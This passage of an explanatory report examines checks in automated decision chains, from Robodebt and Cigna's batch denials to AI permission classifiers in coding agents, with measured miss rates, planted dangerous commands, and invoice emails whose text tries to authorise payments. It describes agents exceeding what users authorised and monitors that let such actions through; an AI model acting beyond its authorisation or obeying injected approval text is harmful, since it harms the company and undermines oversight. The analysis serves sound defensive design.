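Robodebt can be read as a failure of law and honesty in which the software played a minor part. Lawyers had warned that averaging might be unlawful, and officials kept that warning from the people who could have stopped the practice. The software did what the department wanted. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff raised debts from the tax data when people didn't reply, so replacing the program with humans would not have fixed the policy. An extra check added by an engineer would not have lasted long either, because the department had to avoid human involvement to reach its savings target.

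This explains well why Robodebt lasted so long, but it explains the UK suspensions less well. HMRC had legal authority to obtain the travel data, and a government board had approved the data sharing. HMRC relied on a legal discretion to suspend payments while it made enquiries. Nobody had to hide a legal opinion for the chain to stop thousands of correct payments, because HMRC had moved one check to after the suspension.

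Even in Australia, the legal fault and the design fault were closely connected. The law required the department to use a person's actual income in each fortnight, and the missing check would have obtained it. A hard gate that rejected any debt without fortnightly pay records, or equally direct proof of steady earnings, would have enforced the law without anyone having to interpret it. If parliament had made averaging legal, the person in the example would have legally owed A$5,850, although they had correctly reported no income when they needed help.

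The system's design also determined how many people a bad policy could affect. If an officer had been required to obtain pay records for every debt, the department could not have gone from 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week. A designer can add a check that stops unproven debts from reaching a collector unless somebody removes it, but can't make a minister obey the law. It helps if people outside the department must be told when the check is removed, since the department's own managers may be the ones who remove it.

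### What had changed by late 2026

HMRC has made the most specific changes to its chain. When it restarted the process in March 2026, it put a PAYE check back at the start, added ferry and rail records, and gave people a month to reply before it suspended anything. It asked for less evidence and excluded Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland from the checks. At first it took on no more than 50 new cases a week, with a separate team checking how staff handled each one, and it raised the limit to 100 in April. HMRC can still end a claim if the person doesn't reply, but only after a second letter and another month. The board that approves such data sharing now asks agencies each year to declare any changes to their process.

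Australia's government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations in November 2023, some only in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. For example, Cabinet proposals should now state whether they need a change in the law. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a guide for officials who commission new federal laws, states that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision.

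The general law on automated decisions has moved more slowly. The Royal Commission wanted people to have a clear route to a review, plain explanations of how a system works, and published rules that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems. A public consultation on a legal framework ended in January 2025 and is summarised in the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing the framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports.

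Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require people to assess risks, explain decisions and keep humans accountable, and would generally ban automating discretionary judgements, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) says the government was unlikely to support the bill and was still consulting on its own framework.

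In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney judges that the reforms, including those still under consideration, better protect individual rights and have some untested promise against large-scale harm. But Carney thinks they do little about the deeper structural reasons governments build such systems.

Australia was also about to restart another automated welfare system. Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* on 20 October that some of the most severe penalties for people on benefits would resume the following week. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden computer system and failures to apply social security policy. The department responsible said it was making the necessary software changes and improving staff training. Welfare advocates replied that the government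 had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

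## Checks made by rules and by other AI models

A program could have confirmed that a Robodebt file contained fortnightly pay records, because that check takes no judgement. Deciding whether half-crushed boxes are worth the full price requires judgement, so a company that wants a machine to do it needs a second AI model. The table applies five forms of machine check to the $4,800 packaging invoice.

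| Check | Question about the invoice | Catches | Passes | Running cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range test | Is the amount under $10,000, and are the account's check digits valid? | Missing fields, misplaced decimal points | A criminal's valid account; $4,300 misread as $4,800 | Almost nothing | J1, after reading |
| Reconciliation | Do the order, delivery note and account on file agree with the invoice? | Changed accounts, duplicates, missing goods | Errors that are in both records | Little, but someone has to maintain the second record | J2 for orders, J3 for accounts |
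| Permission rule | May this agent pay this sum into this account? | Payments beyond the agent's authority | Wrong payments within it | Almost nothing, once someone has written the rule | J3, before payment |
| Re-computation | Does boxes delivered times agreed price equal the total? | Wrong totals, missed discounts | A wrong delivery count, a wrong recipient | Little, if the inputs are in a database | J2, after matching |
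| Judgment by a model | Does the correspondence support paying in full? | Problems in free text that nobody wrote a rule for | Plausible errors, and errors it shares with the agent | Cents and seconds | J3, after the cheaper tests |

### What fixed rules can test

An output can have a valid format and still be wrong. Jing, Chen and colleagues found in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) that this is also true of a checker's verdicts. They had AI models decide whether actions such as refunds were authorised. The same refund was lawful under an active delegation but forbidden once someone had revoked that delegation.

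When Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had to state its findings with each decision, the program could not read its answer in 117 to 124 of 160 cases. The program blocked the action in each of those cases, so a count of blocked actions would have made the checker look strict. Forcing the output into a valid format made all 160 decisions readable, but the model still approved up to 6 of the 80 forbidden requests and refused 11 or 12 of the 80 lawful ones.

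Stricter rules usually stop more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025), automated checks that inspected programs without running them caught 76% of the faulty programs but also flagged half of the sound ones. Relaxing the rules cut false alarms to 20% and detection to 42%. Many false alarms were for code that might work well but lacked a recommended precaution. The paper gives a false alarm rate of 8.6% for a method that runs tests on the code, which is the software version of re-computation. For an invoice, multiplying the number of boxes by the price per box likewise gives a firmer answer than asking whether the total looks normal.

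A rule can also raise false alarms because the chain never recorded the information the rule needs. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested a list of approved recipients, among other rules. In 15 of the 22 runs with false alarms, the user had named the recipient only in free text, which the list did not use. In one of those runs, the alarm also exposed a real mistake by the agent, which was sending money to the placeholder "UNKNOWN_IBAN". A form with a field for the recipient would prevent such false alarms without loosening the rule.

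Permission rules work best when they cover both the tool and its arguments, which are the values the agent fills in. A rule can then allow payments of up to $5,000 without allowing all payments. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a design in which these rules can be stored in a file that the model cannot access, and the program refuses any capability that a developer has not declared.

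Written instructions to the agent are a weaker substitute for an enforced gate. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a file of written rules and an enforced gate. The agents rarely attempted a forbidden request, but the gate still denied some in 5 of 90 steps.

Many instructions are hard to turn into permission rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared developers' written security rules for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the product's built-in controls. A classifier estimated that the controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, and human reviewers' labels suggest the true share is lower. A permission rule can block a command or a file path, but "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, and "never pay for damaged goods" depends on the condition of the goods.

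### Fixed tests and model judges in one experiment

Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, set four conditions for verifying an agent's work:

- The verdict comes from a component other than the one that did the work.
- The controlling program enforces the verdict, so the agent cannot treat it as advice.
- Each checker examines one level of the task, such as the whole request, the plan or a single step. A rejection then shows where the fault began.
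- Each level allows a limited number of rejections, after which the agent stops and names the level that failed.

These conditions are weaker than full independence, because a second call to the same model counts as a separate component and the checker does not need separate evidence.

At each level, fixed tests run first, and a model judge checks only the outputs that pass. Afoud and Wu tried part of this design on questions that need four linked look-ups among 20 paragraphs. They compared five set-ups in 47 runs, all using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

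Without verification, the agent did not answer any of the questions. It either reached its limit of 12 steps or, when the researchers removed the limit, kept calling tools until the model's provider cut it off. With fixed tests and no separate planning stage, it answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. The second run of each question exactly repeated the first, so the eight correct runs represent four of the five questions.

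Fixed tests made 24 rejections and the judges made three. For both, one in three rejections led to a correction, so fixed tests produced eight of the nine corrections. The judges had fewer opportunities because only one of the five set-ups included them and they saw only what the fixed tests had passed.

The judges were the same small model as the worker, so they probably missed the same errors. The verified set-ups also blocked repeated identical tool calls, which alone may have prevented the endless loops. No set-up gave a confident wrong answer, the kind of error a judge should be most useful for catching. Such answers did appear in a few informal runs with larger models, and the judge rejected some that the fixed tests had passed.

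Checking each step separately is not enough. In one failure, a planning stage had divided a question about an explorer into four steps. Step two returned a person's name, but step three treated that name as a region and looked for its explorer. Every answer passed its tests because it was present, had the type its own step required and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. A test that compared the type step two returned with the type step three needed would have caught the error. The equivalent for an invoice is a test at J3 that the account belongs to the supplier.

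Afoud and Wu also recommend writing fixed tests for errors that a judge keeps catching. Their agent once submitted an unfilled placeholder as its answer, which passed all the fixed tests but was rejected by the judge. A new test for this took three lines of code. If a payables team's judge keeps finding invoices dated before their purchase orders, the team can write a rule for that and save the judge for harder questions.

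### How much a current model judge misses

The newest measurements come from code review. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 code changes to review, all written by AI agents for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the project's usual tests, but 55 were classed as wrong after stricter tests and a later review. The models could read the code and run their own tests, and they worked at low, medium or high effort.

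The AI reviewers missed between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. Opus, the strongest model, missed 47% of the wrong changes at medium effort and 45% at high effort, and rejected 6% of the correct ones at both. Haiku, the smallest model, missed 78% at low effort. Average costs ranged from 0.2 to 12 cents per review.

An earlier check had already let these errors through, so the results are relevant to a company considering a second check. But the miss rates may be overstated. For 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked for, so accepting them may have been right.

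Asking the same model again probably wouldn't help much. Opus reviewed 20 of the changes a second time at high effort and gave each one the same verdict as before.

A judge that performed as Opus did at medium effort would miss nine or ten of the invented company's 20 wrong invoices a month. Placing that judge at J3 would still be worth about $41 per invoice under the earlier assumptions, mainly because each wrong payment costs so much. False alarms would cost about $1.12 per invoice, more than ten times the price of the review.

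Adding a second judge can greatly increase false alarms. Jing and colleagues also tested models on 1,215 access requests with formal policies. Qwen3.5-27B approved only one of 448 forbidden requests. Requiring approval from a second model, Safeguard, removed that error but blocked another 171 requests that the policies allowed. Ordinary policy software decided every request correctly, so a company that can write a permission as a formal rule has little reason to use a model to check it.

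### Automatic permission in coding agents

Coding agents run commands that can delete files or send data elsewhere. A permission classifier is a model that decides whether a proposed command may run without asking a person. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan now start with a permission classifier called auto mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the tool's first version. Fixed rules allow harmless actions such as reading a file, as well as edits inside the project. Most other actions go to a quick filter, and anything it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons about the case. This second stage can only clear actions that the filter has flagged, so it cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%.

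Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same product by researchers outside the company. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent, which reviews requests to act outside the sandbox, the closed-off area where the agent may work freely.

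| Measured by | Test | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version | 52 unwanted actions from real sessions; 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 sessions with one planted dangerous command each | 11% | Not given |
| Ji and colleagues | 253 actions under deliberately ambiguous instructions | 81% | 20% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Invented cases of agents exceeding their instructions; real requests at OpenAI | 10% | Under 1% |

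The 17% rests on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues' 81% partly reflects file edits that never reached the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70% of the bad actions that did reach it, with 32% false alarms. The ambiguous instructions probably explain more of the gap. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A request to clean up some code, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

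Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. This and other changes cut the share of attacks it missed in a synthetic test set from 12% to 7%. Neither company treats its classifier as a guarantee, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises changing the sandbox's fixed limits instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

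Giving a check better evidence can reduce both misses and false alarms. The command "make clean" runs whatever the project's files list under that name, so it may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a requested command destroys a protected file, and paired each with a safe task that has the same request and command.

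| What the AI approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The trial run took place in a sandbox that the software could restore. In a separate benchmark, the observed effects added only about 0.2 cents to the cost of a task. A weaker approver gained less from the same evidence. Its false alarms fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

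A payment can't have a trial run of this kind, but the payment tool can calculate how much money would go to which account and what the company would still owe the supplier. The tool can then show the judge that result alongside the agent's request.

### Self-review and agents that review each other

The cheapest way to have a model check an agent's answer is to ask the agent to review it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) distinguishes this from correction with outside help, such as a search result or a failed test. It reports that recent studies found limited or unstable gains from unaided self-correction. Some earlier successes had depended on giving the model information about the right answer.

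Models can correct a mistake in a user's message but miss the same mistake in their own earlier output, according to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026). Training can reduce this problem. Repeated review can also make answers worse. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models flagged more of their wrong answers over successive rounds but recognised fewer of their correct ones. In most cases, they made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

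Simple arithmetic explains why a reviewer that can rewrite answers is risky when most of them are right. Let q be the share of wrong answers, a the share of those that the reviewer fixes, and b the share of correct answers that it breaks. Review helps only if

q·a > (1 − q)·b.

If 2% of invoices are wrong and the reviewer fixes 30% of those, then b, the share of correct invoices it breaks, must stay below about 0.6% for it to fix more invoices than it breaks. At 1,000 invoices a month, a reviewer that broke 1% of the correct ones would fix six and break nearly ten. It is safer to let the reviewer only hold an invoice and have someone else correct it from the source documents.

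The same arithmetic applies when agents review each other. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026), two small models answered multiple-choice questions, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers. A third model acted as judge.

In cybersecurity, Phi-3's score rose from 60% to 93%. It corrected 20 of its 23 wrong answers and changed one of its 35 correct answers to a wrong one. The other model, Gemma-2, had scored 88% alone, so much of this gain came from reading a better model's reasoning. In networking, where Gemma-2 began at 91%, Gemma-2 corrected five of its answers and changed six from right to wrong. Compared with Gemma-2's original networking answers, the judge corrected seven and got nine wrong that Gemma-2 had gotten right.

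Sakib and Das also propose measuring how much two agents' reasoning differs, to warn of possible errors while the agents work. They report no detection or false alarm rate for this measure, so their experiment is stronger evidence for exchanging reasoning with a stronger model than for using the measure as a monitor. Little evidence shows where to place such monitors. *AgentSoV* (2026) notes that no dedicated benchmark yet tests how to place a limited number of them among agents.

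A reviewer with new evidence has a better chance of catching problems. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 reviewer that could read the whole code repository and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

### Text from outside must not authorise an action

An invoice email may legitimately supply an amount, an order number and a new bank account. It may also contain a sentence saying that somebody has approved the account. A language model receives both the email and the company's instructions as text, so it may treat that sentence as permission. The chain should treat the email's details as claims to check, and accept permission only from the company's staff and rules.

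Anthropic builds this separation into auto mode's classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results that tools return. Text in a web page or file therefore can't directly cause it to approve an action. But without those results, the classifier sometimes can't distinguish a reference number the agent found in a document from one the agent made up.

When one agent delegates to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from a user, so a task that nobody requested can look fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison, and checks again when the results come back.

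The most important place for a check is where outside text becomes a tool argument. In the invoice chain, this happens at J3, when the account number from the email enters the payment call. A fixed rule there should compare the number with the supplier's record. The tool that edits supplier records needs its own check, so that an agent can't copy the emailed number into the record first.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested a similar rule on agents that approve requests for access to an account. The rule compared the account in each request with the one the user had named. It allowed all 73 authorised runs and blocked all five approvals for the wrong account. But the program that read the user's instructions could parse only two fixed sentence forms. A program that handles free text would make mistakes, so a company should record the supplier and the account in separate fields.

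An approval also has to apply to one exact action. In *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, each approval covers a particular resource and particular parameters, and the test policy never treats a tool's text as approval. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) likewise tests whether a trading strategy's approval wrongly carries over after someone changes the strategy. For the packaging invoice, an approval should name the supplier, the account and the $4,800, and lapse if any of them changes.

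Some suppliers really do change banks, so a payment that fails the comparison at J3 has to wait for a clerk's phone call.

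## People as the check

Two clerks at the invented company can each release payments to suppliers whose bank accounts have recently changed. The first has the old contract, phones the supplier, and can leave a payment on hold for a week. The second sees 400 lines on a screen, each marked "verified", above a button that approves them all. In both cases, the company could truthfully tell an auditor that a person approves every payment.

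The first clerk carries out a real review, because that clerk could reach a different decision and make it stick. The second carries out a nominal review, which only adds a person's name to the software's decision. A real review has five requirements:

| The reviewer needs | Real review at J3 | Nominal review at J3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source evidence | The contract, the delivery note and the original email | A line that reads "verified" |
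| Time | Enough to phone the supplier | A second or two per line |
| Competence | Knows the suppliers and how invoice fraud works | Has never seen a purchase order |
| Authority | The payment waits until the clerk releases it | The clerk can add a comment while the payment goes out |
| No penalty for disagreeing | The manager values caught errors | The manager ranks clerks by invoices cleared |

A review can become a formality if any one of these is missing. Citigroup's trader had the authority to stop the $444 billion order but dismissed the warnings without reading them all. HMRC's staff could decide whether to suspend child benefit but had no payroll evidence in front of them.

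### Cigna's batch denials

In many US states, a health insurer must have a doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this step. In a process known as PxDx, Cigna's software checked the procedure on each claim against a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for the diagnosis. It sent mismatches to doctors employed by Cigna as medical directors.

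Former employees told the reporters that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Spending six minutes on each claim would have taken 12,100 hours, the full-time work of about 36 doctors over the same two months.

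The directors had the medical training and the formal authority to disagree, but according to the report, they lacked the evidence and the time. Cigna also sent them monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, so a doctor who stopped to read a file would have looked slow.

Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims without looking at them, because processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so PxDx did not replace a careful review of these claims. In the value formula, c was too high for the money at stake, and PxDx made denials worthwhile by cutting c to almost nothing. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim.

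A doctor's review can catch wrong denials by Cigna's system because a list of codes leaves out most of a patient's circumstances. For example, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency, and an outside reviewer later ruled that the test was medically necessary. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. If that were true of every claim it flagged, a doctor's signature would add nothing, and Cigna could openly call the denials automatic.

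Cigna's lawyers dispute this account in the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) for a California lawsuit. They say that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies in its answer to the complaint that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that this promise does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, so it has not found that Cigna's directors worked this way. It also dismissed the claim for unpaid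 benefits and removed three of the six patients from the remaining claims because the evidence showed that PxDx had not processed their cases.

The court's *Minute Order* (2026) gave the patients until 15 October 2026 to ask for class-action status. In August 2026, both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking to move that deadline to 29 October, with the last brief on the question due in March 2027. The schedule at the time set the trial for 30 November 2027.

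### The nH Predict lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The case against UnitedHealth is more about whether reviewers were free to disagree with the software than about how long they spent on each claim. The software, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital and gives a target discharge date. Patients and the estates of patients who have died are suing over care that UnitedHealth stopped covering.

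Most of the best-known statements about nH Predict are still allegations. Patients claim that the model has a 90% error rate and that UnitedHealth knows this (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). The complaint bases that rate on denials reversed after an appeal, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of all the model's predictions. STAT, a health news site, reported an internal goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days (described in InsuranceNewsNet, *Minnesota judge*). The complaint also cites STAT for the claim that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who did not follow the model (Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*).

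If the 1% goal applied to each patient, a prediction of 20 days would have left a margin of about five hours. A clinician who thought the patient needed one more day would have missed the target. If the goal applied to the average across many patients, clinicians would have had much more freedom in individual cases.

The court has left open whether nH Predict made any coverage decisions. In February 2025 it allowed the contract claims to proceed because UnitedHealth's documents said that physicians and clinical staff would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, how it rewarded staff, and what its internal AI review board did. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's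 denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the software and its maker's services. The timing suggests a link, but other policy changes could also have raised the rate.

UnitedHealth calls that idea a "faulty premise", and its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies nearly all the allegations. No class had been certified by then. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting certification and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because in a *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September the court extended an earlier deadline and asked the parties to propose further changes. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists another scheduling order on 18 September.

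### Automation bias

Even reviewers who have evidence, time and no pressure to agree tend to give too much weight to a machine's suggestions. Psychologists call this automation bias. Reviewers may miss a problem that the machine did not flag, or follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students in a simulated flight task had to watch gauges and respond to events. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

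Trained professionals make errors similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
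|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns reflects both the help from good suggestions and the harm from bad ones. For a company choosing a check, the right-hand column matters most, because a reviewer is there to catch the machine's errors. Experience roughly doubled the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists overcame, but even the most experienced group overcame fewer than half.

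The size of the effect varies with the task. In a systematic review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) combined results from studies of decision aids and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. That is much less than the mammography figures might suggest, so a company should measure the effect on its own work.

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the system's can reduce the bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, for example by deciding first or by waiting for the suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation did, although people liked the most effective ones least. At J3, the clerk could type the account number from the old contract before the screen shows the number on the invoice. A program could then compare the two.

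### Why 97% approval is not the worst number

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. An earlier figure, discussed in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, was 93%. Anthropic's engineers attribute the high approval rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

But careful reviewers can also have a high approval rate. The J3 check in the earlier example approves about 97.5% of all invoices and is still worth $58.80 per invoice. To tell careful approval from careless approval, somebody has to know which requests should have been refused.

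In Anthropic's test with 1,053 planted commands, human testers stopped only 143, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax's blog post on the results. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because long sessions may also have involved different work from short ones. Even the early rate was poor, which suggests that many users could not recognise the danger from a single command.

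The same post reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes before it starts work. A plan shows what the agent intends and why, which gives a person something to disagree with. Users may reject a plan only because they want a different design, though, which weakens the comparison. The figure still shows that people don't approve everything an agent proposes.

Low-stakes prompts make important ones less effective because they look alike and compete for the user's attention. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who spends 20 seconds on each request will read for 33 minutes a day and see a dangerous one about once every ten working days. Nearly all of that reading makes no difference, so the user learns to approve requests without reading them. If fixed rules safely handle 95 of the daily requests, the user can spend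 the same 33 minutes on the other five, which is more than six minutes each. The rules must pass the dangerous requests on to the user, so the commit point is a better basis for choosing those five than the agent's own account of what is risky.

### When the law treats a score as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by splitting the process between one firm that produces a score and another that makes the decision.

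The EU's Court of Justice considered such a chain in Case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a person a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score. The person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only general information. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

On 7 December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. Otherwise nobody would have to explain a refusal properly, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and the agency would have made no decision. The German court that referred the case had noted that lenders refused almost every loan application with a low score. An employee's signature at the lender therefore doesn't settle who made the decision.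 The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so national courts have to judge it from the facts. The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so a packaging firm with a low credit limit could not normally use this ruling.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used for credit scoring and public benefits. Their makers must design each one so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or bans targets for how often reviewers agree with the system.

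These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR, and its rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". When organisations assess this, they must consider how far the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). The Act does not define "meaningful" by time spent or documents reviewed, but ministers can add detail through regulations.

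UK law allows most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. If such a decision significantly affects someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. An organisation that treats a batch signature as meaningful human involvement could therefore fail to provide these protections.

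### Can a duty of human oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared what 41 policies expected of people with the evidence on how people use algorithms. The policies relied on people to notice and correct errors, but the research suggested that people often can't do this reliably. Green concludes that such rules can legitimise faulty or controversial systems, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That person may also take the blame when the system fails.

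Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both arguments to public review. HMRC would have had to do this before it suspended anyone's child benefit. However, the procedure is burdensome for low-stakes software, and a public review could still approve a bad system if the evidence came only from the agency.

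Some security specialists conclude instead that people should be removed from many approval loops. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) points out that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands. Anthropic's results strengthen this case. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands. If people then reviewed every command it let through, including every ordinary one, and still caught 13.6% of the planted ones, they would stop about 16 more. That would cut the miss rate only from 11% to 9.5%.

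For routine prompts, that is a good reason to let software decide. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and it compared a classifier with people who had to judge commands during a stream of other prompts. The result is weak evidence about a clerk who phones a supplier and so has evidence the classifier doesn't have. A person can also notice that a rule is unfair to someone its authors never considered, but this helps only if the job allows them to act on it.

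A company with a nominal review should therefore remove it or make it real. Removing it at least stops the company from counting on a check it doesn't have. Where the law or the size of the possible harm calls for a person's judgement, the company has to pay to meet the five requirements.

### Testing whether a human check works

Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether reviewers catch them. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage to see whether screeners notice. A payables team could mix 50 invented bad invoices into the normal queue over several months, without telling the clerks which ones. If the clerks stop 40, their detection rate is 80%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. The planted invoices should resemble the errors the team worries about most, and a hard gate must prevent any of them from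 being paid.

The disagreement rate is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Based on the J3 figures, clerks who review 2,000 invoices a day should stop about 50. If they stop three, either the invoices are much better than the company thinks or the clerks aren't reading them. If they stop 300, most of the stops are probably false alarms. The company should also check what happens after a clerk disagrees, because reviewers have no real authority if a manager routinely reverses their refusals.

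The time spent on a case can show that a review was incomplete. If opening the email and comparing it with the contract takes at least a minute, a reviewer who approves the case in two seconds can't have done both. A long time is weaker evidence of a full review, because a clerk can leave a file open over lunch, so the records should also show whether the reviewer opened the source documents. Managers should use these times to find cases that were reviewed too fast. Ranking reviewers by speed, as Cigna's scorecards reportedly did, encourages them to rush.

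A company can check whether it has enough reviewers before it builds anything. If 2,000 cases a day need six minutes each, the work comes to

2,000 × 6 = 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours a day.

At six minutes per case, a reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day completes 60 cases. The company therefore needs 34 reviewers for its 2,000 daily cases, plus cover for holidays and busy days. If it employs only five, they can spend six minutes on each of 300 cases or 54 seconds on each of the 2,000. If a proper review takes six minutes, the company should send them the 300 cases where a person is most likely to change the outcome and use other checks for the remaining 1,700.

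## Appeals, random samples and corrections after the action

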